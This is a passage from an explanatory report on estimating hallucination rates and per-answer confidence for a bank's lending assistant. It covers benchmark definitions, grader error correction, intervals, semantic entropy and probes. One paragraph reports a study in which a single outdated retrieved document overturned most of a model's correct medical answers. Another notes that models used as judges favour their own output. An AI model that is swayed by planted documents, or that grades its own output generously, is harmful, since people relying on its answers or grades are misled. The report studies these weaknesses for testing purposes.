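In another experiment, Chakrabarti adjusted the models' probabilities to shrink the variance while keeping the average difference from the oracle the same. This reduced later unsupported claims by 35–74%, which is good evidence that the variance contributes to snowballing. But the method requires running the oracle alongside the model, and a bank with access to the oracle would probably use that stronger model instead.

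The paper's opening claim that bigger language models are less reliable is true only in the sense that their accuracy declines more over the course of an answer. On one set of questions, evidence supported about 75% of the largest Qwen3 model's claims and 37% of the smallest's. All the models tested were far smaller than leading commercial ones and ran without extended reasoning.

Errors are unlikely to snowball in the lending assistant's short answers. The risk is greater if an officer asks it to explain a whole policy, because an early false statement can lead to others that are less likely to show up as model uncertainty. Checking each statement against the policy document would test its accuracy without relying on the model's own probabilities.

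## Measuring the hallucination rate for a stated use

A hallucination rate describes a model and a set of questions together. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, defines it as the probability that a model hallucinates on an input drawn at random from the inputs of interest:

R = E[H(x)]

Here H(x) is 1 if the answer to question x contains a hallucination and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average over all the questions people ask. Nobody can mark every answer, so a tester estimates R from the share of hallucinations in a sample.

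To estimate the lending assistant's hallucination rate, the bank has to define an error, draw questions from real use, choose a denominator, mark the answers, correct for marking mistakes and state an interval. Some of these choices can change the estimate severalfold.

### Defining an error and drawing the questions

The bank should define an error in writing before anyone reads the answers, so that nobody can adjust the definition to suit the results. For example, it could count an answer as wrong if it contradicts the policy in force that day, or if an officer who followed it would make a decision the policy forbids. The second condition catches an answer that gives the general limit correctly but leaves out the exception for new flats. The definition should also cover qualified answers, such as "probably 80%, but check the policy", because researchers disagree about whether those count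 as hallucinations.

The best source of questions is a random sample from the assistant's logs, exactly as staff typed them, including questions that are ambiguous or have no answer in the policy. Questions written by the project team tend to be clearer than real ones and are more likely to have an answer. Complaints are also a poor source, because officers complain only about the errors they notice. Before launch there are no logs, so the bank could use questions from a pilot group or from whoever answers policy queries now.

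A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If 5% of questions concern the largest loans, a sample of 1,000 will include about 50 such questions. Even if the assistant got all 50 right, its true error rate on these questions could be almost 6%. The bank can draw extra questions about the largest loans and report the error rate on them separately. When it calculates the overall rate, it should weight those questions at 5%, their share of all questions.

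### What the rate is a share of

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual knowledge from a company that compares AI models, shows how much the denominator matters. Accuracy on this benchmark is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so declining to answer costs nothing. The hallucination rate is

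wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The benchmark's hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. It therefore answered about 12% of questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is about 12% of all questions, but about 57% (12 out of 21) by the benchmark's definition. Because the published figures are rounded, the 57% could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

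The lowest rate on the benchmark is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. At high effort, Carbon's rate is 11% and its accuracy is 58%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). So at high effort it got 4–5% of all questions wrong and declined or only partly answered about 37–38%.

The table compares these models with two others. Artificial Analysis published some of the figures, and the rest follow from them by arithmetic.

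| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Benchmark's hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 4–5% | 37–38% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |

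Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus under the benchmark's definition, but it gives fewer wrong answers to the same questions, both per question asked and per answer given. The benchmark divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, and that number is smaller for Fable because it answers more questions correctly. For example, a model with 96 right answers and 4 wrong ones has a hallucination rate of 100%, while a model with no right answers, 4 wrong ones and 96 refusals has a rate of 4%.

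The benchmark's rate is still useful for its stated purpose, measuring how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know. It's easy to confuse this with how often users receive false answers, which the rate does not measure. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) ran under a headline that called Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate", and a reader could easily miss how often Carbon gives no full answer. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate on the benchmark, at 8%.

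The net score also assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, because it deducts one point for each wrong answer. On that basis, Fable beats Carbon at high effort by 67 to 54. With the nine-point penalty used earlier to illustrate open-rubric evaluation, Fable would score about −29 and Carbon about 20. They would tie at a penalty of roughly three points. A bank that considers a wrong loan limit much worse than no answer might therefore prefer Carbon, although either model might have declined to answer more often if told about a heavier penalty.

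The bank should publish the lending assistant's coverage and two error rates. Managers can use the first, wrong answers as a share of all questions, to work out how many false answers staff receive each day. Officers can use the second, wrong answers as a share of answers given, to judge how far to trust the answer on the screen.

### Marking the answers and correcting for the grader

A person who knows the policy can mark each answer, but marking thousands takes a long time, so many testers use a second language model to grade them. The grader also makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of right answers it passes. The bank can estimate both by having people mark a sample of answers and comparing their marks with the grader's.

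Suppose the grader flags 60 of 1,000 answers from the lending assistant, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97. These figures are invented. The flagged answers are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

share flagged = sensitivity × R + (1 − specificity) × (1 − R)

Solving for the true error rate gives

R = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.82, or about 3.7%

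Counting answers gives the same result. If 37 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the grader catches about 31 of them. It also flags 3% of the 963 correct answers, or about 29. Nearly half of the 60 flagged answers are therefore correct. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

When errors are rare, specificity matters far more than sensitivity, because the grader has so many right answers it could flag by mistake. The table shows how the corrected rate changes when either measure changes and the other stays fixed.

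| Change to the grader | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7% |
| Specificity 0.96 instead of 0.97 | 2.5% |
| Specificity 0.98 instead of 0.97 | 4.8% |
| Sensitivity 0.75 instead of 0.85 | 4.2% |
| Sensitivity 0.95 instead of 0.85 | 3.3% |

A one-point change in specificity affects the result more than a ten-point change in sensitivity. The bank should therefore have people check many correct answers rather than concentrate on the wrong ones.

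A bank can't assume that its grader is as good as this one. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested language models as checkers of written requirements, the statements of what a product must do. Claude Opus 4.1 had a sensitivity of 3%, and the newer Claude Opus 4.7 ranged from 13% to 50%. Judging whether a requirement is well written is a vaguer task than comparing a loan limit with a policy, so a lending grader would probably do better. Still, sensitivity differed enough between the two models that the bank should measure its grader again whenever the grading model changes. With a sensitivity of 0.13 and a specificity of 0.97, the divisor in the formula would be 0.10, and any chance error in the share flagged would grow tenfold.

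The bank can also do without the formula by having people check all 60 flagged answers and a random sample of the other 940. They can then count the false alarms directly and estimate how many errors the grader missed. With these figures the grader would have missed five or six errors, so a small sample of the 940 might contain none of them.

### How precise the estimate is

A different sample of 1,000 questions would have produced a different number of flags. For a share p of n answers, the usual 95% interval is p plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 60 flags in 1,000 answers, that is 6% plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. The correction divides this margin by 0.82, so the interval around the corrected rate of 3.7% is roughly 1.9% to 5.5%. If the assistant answers 1,000 questions in a day, it gives about 19 to 55 wrong answers. Marking four times as many answers would halve the interval.

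This range leaves out uncertainty in the grader's sensitivity and specificity. If the bank had estimated specificity from 500 right answers and sensitivity from 100 wrong ones, the range would widen to about 1.1% to 6.2%. Almost all of the extra width comes from uncertainty in the specificity estimate.

The formula fails when a test finds no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. Suppose people mark 300 answers and every one is right. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would make it less likely, so 1% is the 95% upper limit. Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives approximately the same limit. At 1,000 answers a day, a perfect score on 300 questions is compatible with ten wrong answers a day, and the bank would need about 3,000 answers without an error to bring the limit down to one a day. If the marker catches only 85%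 of errors, the limit after 300 clean answers rises to about 1.2%.

These calculations assume that each answer is a separate piece of evidence. If a tester asks 30 questions ten times each and the assistant always gives the same reply to the same question, the 300 answers contain no more information than 30. If none of them contained an error, the upper limit on the hallucination rate would be nearly 10%.

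Repeating questions does help when comparing systems on a fixed set of questions. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares companies that host the same openly available models, using the same questions for each. In the long-document test, the testers raised the number of repeats per question from 10 to 25 and updated the answer key and grader. The average 95% interval narrowed from plus or minus 4.7 points to plus or minus 2.6, making it easier to tell whether one host is worse than another on those questions. A bank that wants to predict errors on new questions gains more from adding different questions.

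### Why a benchmark score is not the bank's rate

Public benchmarks are useful for choosing between models, but their questions differ from those that a bank's staff ask. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, AA-Omniscience v1.1 has 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once without tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that the first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and that even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. The best score is now 67, although the makers have removed questions that had become too easy. Fable's 12% is therefore an error rate on questions that the benchmark's makers chose to challenge leading models.

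Changing the questions can change the rate a great deal. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 15% for the model on the first version of the question set. A month later, Argon's rate on v1.1 was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%. For v1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed easy and public questions, added new ones and revised those that were ambiguous or erroneous. Some of Argon's good answers may have been marked wrong on the old set, though Google might also have changed the model.

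The documents supplied to the assistant can cause errors as well as correct them. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of questions correctly without documents, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that had been right. Testing the model alone would not reveal this weakness, so the bank has to test the whole system, including the documents it fetches.

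Contamination occurs when benchmark questions get into a model's training data. The model may then memorize the answers, and its score will overstate its accuracy on new questions. Artificial Analysis compared results on public and private questions across 86 models and found that public scores averaged only 0.2 points lower. This is good evidence that publishing some questions did not inflate scores in general, though an average could hide a few contaminated models. A bank's developers can also contaminate their own test by adjusting the assistant's instructions until it passes a set of questions. They then need a fresh set to measure the error rate.

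Models also change faster than researchers can publish results about them. In September 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. By mid-November, Google had released four models in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the publications covered models at least a year old.

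A bank may be unable to repeat a published test because the model tested is no longer available. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) counted 20,575 papers that used closed models from major providers. By June 2026, 72% of them relied on at least one model that its provider had retired or scheduled for retirement, and 34% relied on at least one that the provider had shut down.

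The same model can perform differently depending on who hosts it. Hosts may limit the length of its answers, introduce bugs, or store its parameters less precisely to save money. In the Endpoint Accuracy Index, 24 of 103 hosted versions scored statistically below the copy that Artificial Analysis ran itself. The bank's record of an error rate should therefore include the model, host, settings and test date.

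For long answers, the hallucination rate also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. If an explanation of a policy contains 20 claims and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about a third of such explanations will contain at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%). If errors cluster, as they do when one false claim leads to another, fewer explanations will contain errors, but those that do will contain more of them. AA-Omniscience marks one answer per question, so its rate does not carry over to long explanations. HalluHard, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, is closer to that use.

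### Weaknesses that fade and answers that change overnight

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, measured how quickly published findings about language models go out of date. They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend for each finding and called the finding expired if the effect expected in September 2026 was a fifth of the original or less.

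| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Fabricated citations, miscounted letters, giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Hallucinations in niche subjects, invented names of software packages |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements rather than lack of ability |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Models used as judges favouring their own output |

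Fabricated citations show how large the change can be. In 2023, two other researchers asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and both models rarely invented a citation. A bank that rejected language models because of the 2023 figure would be rejecting them for a weakness that leading models have mostly lost.

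A weakness that counts as expired can still occur, however. Under the one-fifth rule, a fabrication rate that fell from 55% to 11% would count as expired, and a finding can expire on the overall trend while remaining strong in individual models. Well-known weaknesses may also have faded faster than obscure ones, because developers knew about them and could work on them. Hallucinations on niche subjects, the closest match to a bank's lending policy, have weakened but not expired.

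The finding about judges affects marking because a grader that scores its own output too generously may pass wrong answers from the model it is based on, which would lower its sensitivity. The bank should choose a grader from a different developer, or at least measure the grader's sensitivity on the assistant's wrong answers.

Answers can also change from one day to the next. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

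The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims on the more sensitive subjects. But some gave outdated information as current or missed a change in policy, and several gave a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a handful of cases the answers were inconsistent over time, and one chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer.

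The first two faults would be serious in a lending assistant, because a bank changes its limits and may vary them by region or product. Because of the inconsistency, a bank that runs its whole test on one day could miss an error that appears the next. Most failures in Humanity's First Exam also came from inconsistency, but a daily test can catch changes in the product as well as random variation between answers.

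Full Fact's design is better for detecting such changes than for estimating an overall rate. Ten weeks of daily questions produce about 1,540 answers from each chatbot but cover only 22 questions. The bank could ask a small fixed set of questions every day to detect changes, and spread its random sample of real questions over several weeks to estimate the error rate.

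## Estimating confidence in a single answer

An officer needs a confidence score for each answer to judge whether that answer is likely to be wrong. The lending assistant's overall error rate, say 37 wrong answers out of 1,000 in a day, doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Researchers have built confidence scores from token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers to the same question, and the model's internal activity. On factual questions, most of these scores separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance. But a bank can rarely use them to remove most of the errors without also withholding many right answers.

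### The probability of the answer's tokens

The cheapest score uses numbers that the model has already calculated. The software takes the logarithm of each token's probability and averages them over the m tokens of the answer:

s = (1/m) × Σ log p(tᵢ | question, t₁…tᵢ₋₁)

Averaging keeps long answers from scoring lower just because their scores are products of more probabilities. The method needs only one generated answer and no examples marked right or wrong.

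*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) tested this score on six openly available models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. The models answered short factual questions, and a separate model graded the answers. The AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.86. It rose with size among the three Llama models, but the largest Qwen3 model had the lowest AUROC of the six.

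An average can hide the one doubtful token that matters. Suppose the assistant writes "The limit is 80%", and the four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.5. The average is about 0.80 per token, although "80%", the only token an officer cares about, had a probability of 0.5. The opposite mistake occurs when the model could have phrased the same fact in many ways. Each phrasing then has a low probability, so the answer looks doubtful even though only the wording was in doubt.

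The score also misses false answers that the model gives a high probability. Asaria and colleagues found that 36% of all their questions received a wrong answer with a score too high to flag. Their models were small and got between 45% and 76% of the questions wrong, so the share would be lower for a better model. But adjusting the threshold can't remove the problem.

A bank that accesses a model through a provider's interface may not be able to see the token probabilities it needs to estimate confidence. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the bank BNY requested the five most likely candidates for each token. For GPT-5.4, the interface returned only one.

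### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest confidence score to get is the model's own rating from 0 to 100, which any user can ask for. Results on commercial models vary widely. In the largest comparison, Cacioli's *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tested 33 models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions each. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) and *When Words Fall Short* (2026) include tests on mathematics, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) uses questions about tables, and *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) uses a small set of diagnoses.

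| Model | Questions | AUROC of stated confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Medical diagnosis | 0.92 | *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exam questions | 0.81 | Cacioli |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Tables | 0.81 | *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.79 | *Beyond Calibration* |
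| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Exam questions | 0.77 | Cacioli |
| GPT-5.4 | Exam questions | 0.65 | Cacioli |
| GPT-5 mini | Mathematics | 0.64 | *When Words Fall Short* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mathematics | 0.58 | *When Words Fall Short* |

The highest AUROC, GPT-5's, is also the least certain, because the model got about 94% of 108 diagnoses right and so made only about six errors. The same problem arises with accurate models in general, because measuring how well a score picks out wrong answers requires many wrong answers.

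Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC is 0.79 if the tester asks for its confidence after it solves the problem, but 0.50, no better than guessing, if the tester asks beforehand. The order made much less difference for factual recall.

Stated confidence also tends to bunch near the top of the scale. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents, three times each. When GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents, it stated a confidence of 90 or more for all 123 answers, averaging 98.5, but only 83% were right. Claude Fable 5's scores were more informative, since its answers at 90 or above were right 95% of the time and those between 80 and 89 were right 65% of the time. The sample is small. Sánchez also found that the grader had rejected some correct answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" in place of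 "$8.4 million", so the true gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and accuracy is probably narrower.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports an extreme case, a model that runs on users' own devices. The model's average stated confidence on factual questions was 98.8 out of 100, but the AUROC of those confidence scores was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

A model's confidence score can change greatly with small changes in how the question is worded. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats, as a number, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer would lose two points. They decided in advance that a rank correlation of at least 0.60 would show that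 the formats measured the same thing. The correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. When a model had stated a confidence of 90 or more, it still passed 27% of the time.

A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" instead of a number the model states. On questions about tables, this helped some models but cut the AUROC of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.81 to 0.51. A bank therefore can't assume that the best way to get a confidence estimate from one model will work on another.

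### Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning

Other methods estimate confidence from how well a model's answers agree with each other, not from what the model states about itself. They run the same question several times with sampling switched on and compare the answers. Yona and colleagues define confidence in an answer as 1 minus the share of sampled answers that contradict it. This simple agreement score is often called self-consistency.

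Semantic entropy also takes account of how the other answers are spread. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculate it in three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. A language model or a smaller specialised program makes this judgement.
3. Find the share p of answers in each cluster, and calculate the entropy, −Σ p ln p.

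Suppose an officer asks the lending assistant for the loan limit on a holiday home. Seven of the ten sampled answers mean 75%, two mean 80% and one means 85%. These figures are invented. The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

in natural units. The lowest possible value is zero, when all ten answers agree, and the highest is 2.30, when all ten differ. If the three dissenting answers had agreed with one another, the entropy would have been 0.61, and if all three had differed, 0.94. The simple agreement score for the 75% answer would be 0.7 in every case.

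Without clustering, "75%", "three quarters of the value" and "The limit is 75%" would count as three different answers. Ten wordings of the same correct limit could then have an entropy of 2.30. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of six models and five question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording and 0.70 for P(True). The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all from 2023, so the result is mainly of historical interest. A simplified version of semantic entropy that only counts answers, as in the example, worked about as well and needs no token probabilities.

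The obvious drawback is the extra computation. At 1,000 questions a day, taking ten samples per question means generating 10,000 extra answers and comparing them. Long answers take even more computation. To check biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each one into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. An explanation of a whole lending policy would need to be split up and checked in the same way.

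Disagreement among samples doesn't always indicate an error. Pawar and colleagues give the example of how many people sit on a criminal jury, where 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable answers because the number depends on the jurisdiction. An ambiguous question such as "What is the limit?" would produce a similar spread. Clustering answers by meaning can also be too strict. In one test, Farquhar and colleagues' method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different meanings and wrongly marked a correct answer as doubtful.

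### Ten identical wrong answers

In the earlier table of errors, the assistant always gave the outdated 60-month limit for car loans. Ten samples of that answer form one cluster with a share of 1, and because ln 1 is zero, the entropy is zero. Ten correct answers would also score zero, and taking a hundred samples would not change either score.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and aim their method only at errors that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next. The method misses more errors when a model repeats the same ones across samples. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, the answer was wrong in nearly half of the cases where every sample agreed.

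Pawar and colleagues found that the problem was severe on a newer model. They tested 13 scoring methods on seven question sets, several of them about finance. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, far below the 0.79 reported in 2024. Depending on the set, all the samples fell into one cluster for 39% to 99% of the questions that led to hallucinations.

The clustering method probably explains part of that drop. Farquhar and colleagues checked whether answers implied each other, but Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers and merged answers whose lists were similar enough. Two sentences that differ by a single digit can have nearly identical lists. When Pawar and colleagues used the degree of similarity instead of clustering the answers, the AUROC for GPT-5.4 rose from 0.49 to 0.75 on summaries of financial texts and from 0.50 to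 0.77 on handwritten cheques, so the samples had differed in ways that the clusters hid. For a lending assistant, the software should compare the limits themselves, because 80% and 85% differ by only one digit.

The best amount of randomness in the sampling depends on the type of question. Pawar and colleagues found that more randomness helped on questions requiring several facts but hurt badly on ambiguous ones.

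Token probabilities can catch some of the errors that repeated sampling misses. On six of the seven question sets, when all the samples fell into one cluster, the typical hallucinated answer had more uncertain tokens than the typical right one. But between 21% and 56% of those hallucinations looked more certain than the typical right answer. Pawar and colleagues also trained a classifier on both token probabilities and repeated samples. It came within 0.05 of the best AUROC in 20 of 26 comparisons, so it is a sensible starting point for a bank that already has a few hundred marked answers to its own staff's questions.

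No method was best on every question set. For GPT-5.4, even the best of the 13 methods on each set, chosen after seeing the results, had an AUROC of only 0.67 to 0.81. Each set had at most 200 questions, so many of the differences between methods could be due to chance.

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combined disagreement among sampled answers with the doubt expressed in the answers' wording. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answering questions, many of them about obscure subjects, the two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. Combining them raised the AUROC from 0.71 for disagreement alone to 0.76. On general trivia the correlation was 0.59, and combining the measures added almost nothing.

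### Classifiers that read the model's internal activity

As a model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and estimates the probability that the token belongs to a false statement. Its simplest form is

probability = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights learned from examples, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The calculation adds almost nothing to the cost of generating the answer.

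Obtaining the training examples takes the most work. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labelled each item as supported or not, and the researchers trained probes to predict the labels. The labels contained errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a separate test with planted mistakes, the labelling process found 81% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

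Even so, the best probes did much better than sampling. On long answers by Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, their AUROC was 0.90, against 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. On short trivia questions, it was 0.98, against 0.81. These probes also adjusted some of the model's parameters. A plain probe that left the model unchanged reached 0.87 on the long answers and 0.95 on the trivia questions.

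*HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) presents a method that needs no labelled examples. It measures how strongly the hidden states of the question and the answer depend on each other, on the theory that this dependence weakens when a model hallucinates. On six small models, the method performed slightly better on average than the best method that samples several answers, and it took about half the computing time.

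A bank that rents a commercial model can't see its hidden states, but it could feed the finished answer through an openly available model and run a probe on that model's. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on one model typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC when used on another model's text. But all the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small model doesn't contain the information needed to check a large one's answers. The tested models were also far smaller than the current leading commercial models.

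It is also hard to know what a probe has learned. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes on hidden states from before the answer began, to predict whether the sampled answers would disagree. For each model and set of factual questions, they compared the probe at the earliest layer where it worked with a program that only counted words in the question. In 9 of 11 cases the probe did no better. It may have learned which subjects tend to produce disagreement, rather than anything about the particular fact. Probes in later layers did better, but any bank could run the same comparison on its own probe. If a word counter predicts errors as well as the probe does, the probe will probably fail when staff start asking about new products. Farquhar and colleagues saw this kind of failure in an older classifier based on hidden states, which performed worse when the test questions came from a different set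 than the training questions.

### Why a calibrated score is not enough

Researchers often judge confidence scores by their calibration error, the average gap between the score and actual accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues show that a score with a lower calibration error can be worse at separating questions likely to get a right answer from those unlikely to. On 842 questions, the models' stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.070 for agreement among samples. Stated confidence had the lower error because it stayed close to the models' overall accuracy of 28% on nearly every question. Agreement was about twice as good at separating the two groups of questions.

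Yona and colleagues' simulation, described earlier, isolates the loss caused by poor sorting. They gave 25,000 artificial answers overlapping confidence scores, then adjusted the scores until calibration was almost perfect, so that any remaining loss came from the overlap alone. The table shows the simulated loss when errors are cut from 25% to 5%, along with their estimates for better scores. The last three columns are calculated from their figures.

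| AUROC | Right answers withheld | Right answers given, per 100 questions | Wrong answers given, per 100 questions | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 36 | 5 | 12% |
| 0.85 | About 28% | 54 | 5 | 8% |
| 0.95 or above | Less than 5% | More than 71 | 5 | Under 7% |

The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. An officer who received an answer from the first system would still face a 12% chance that it was wrong. To reduce that chance to 5%, the system would have to withhold far more of its right answers, about 97% with the score distributions that Yona and colleagues published, because some wrong answers score as high as the best right ones.

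In real systems, the scores of right and wrong answers can overlap less at the high end. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a trained scoring component had an AUROC of 0.88. At a threshold of 0.5, 95% of the answers it accepted were right, and it withheld 24% of the right answers. The AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so two systems with the same AUROC can differ considerably in how many wrong answers they accept and how many right answers they withhold at the threshold a bank would use.

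The number of right answers withheld for each error caught also depends on the error rate. On long answers, Obeso and colleagues' best probes caught about 70% of the false items and wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones. If a probe did as well on the lending assistant, with its hypothetical 37 errors in 1,000 answers, it would catch 26 errors, miss 11, and withhold about 96 right answers. The share of wrong answers among those given would fall from 3.7% to about 1.3%, but about four in five withheld answers would have been right.

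Using probes to stop a model mid-answer loses more correct answers when the questions are harder. Obeso and colleagues tested this with their probes on Llama 3.3 using SimpleQA, where the model normally attempts about 80% of the questions and gets fewer than 30% of those right. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers, and they concluded that the method was not yet practical.

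### Whether models can separate truth from error

Yona and colleagues conjecture that this loss may be unavoidable because models may be fundamentally unable to separate truths from errors perfectly. As evidence, they cite the published AUROC range of 0.70 to 0.85, probes that work on one set of questions but fail on another, and false answers that models give with high internal confidence. They say an AUROC of 0.95 is far above anything reported for tasks that depend on knowledge.

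Their opponents argue that models encode whether a statement is true, but that researchers have not yet found good enough ways to extract it. Obeso and colleagues' 0.98 on trivia questions supports this side and contradicts the claim that no method reaches 0.95. The result is limited because trivia questions mostly concern well-known facts, whereas the conjecture is about rare ones, and because the probe was trained partly on questions from the same collection. Yona and colleagues reply that good detection across all rare facts would require a single internal representation of truth that covers them all, which they doubt exists.

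Comparing model generations provides another test, because a newer model can improve its AUROC either by stating lower confidence in its wrong answers or by making fewer errors. Cacioli looked at 80 questions that Claude Opus 4.1 had answered wrongly with a stated confidence of at least 70. Opus 4.5 got 35% of them right, and its confidence on those it still got wrong was 7.9 points lower on average. That drop in confidence is a real gain in recognising errors, which the conjecture predicts will be hard. Google's Gemma models improved mainly by making fewer errors. They correctly answered 83% of the questions previously answered wrongly, but stayed almost as confident about the rest. The Opus gains then stalled, with an AUROC of 0.80 for version 4.5, 0.81 for 4.6 and 0.79 for 4.7.

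The strongest evidence that models can keep errors low without withholding many right answers comes from newer models that decline questions on their own. When Yona and colleagues plotted models' results on a set of short factual questions, none combined high accuracy with few wrong answers. On the Artificial Analysis benchmark described earlier, Gemini 4 Carbon now gets 58% of the questions right and only 4–5% wrong. Nobody outside Google knows how many it would get right if it had to answer everything. If the figure were 75%, as in the simulation, Carbon would be withholding 17 of every 75 right answers, or 23%. That is a smaller share than in the simulation at an AUROC of 0.85, for about the same number of errors. If the figure were lower, the share withheld would be smaller still.

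This calculation is indirect, and the benchmark's questions differ from those that Yona and colleagues plotted, but it suggests that the downside of avoiding errors is now smaller than they thought typical. Their literal conjecture, that no model can separate truth from error perfectly, is much harder to dispute. A model that learned from a mistaken web article that the bank charges a 2% fee for early repayment may have no internal sign that this claim is less reliable than others it learned the same way, so someone has to compare its answer with the bank's policy.

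## Grounding answers in retrieved documents

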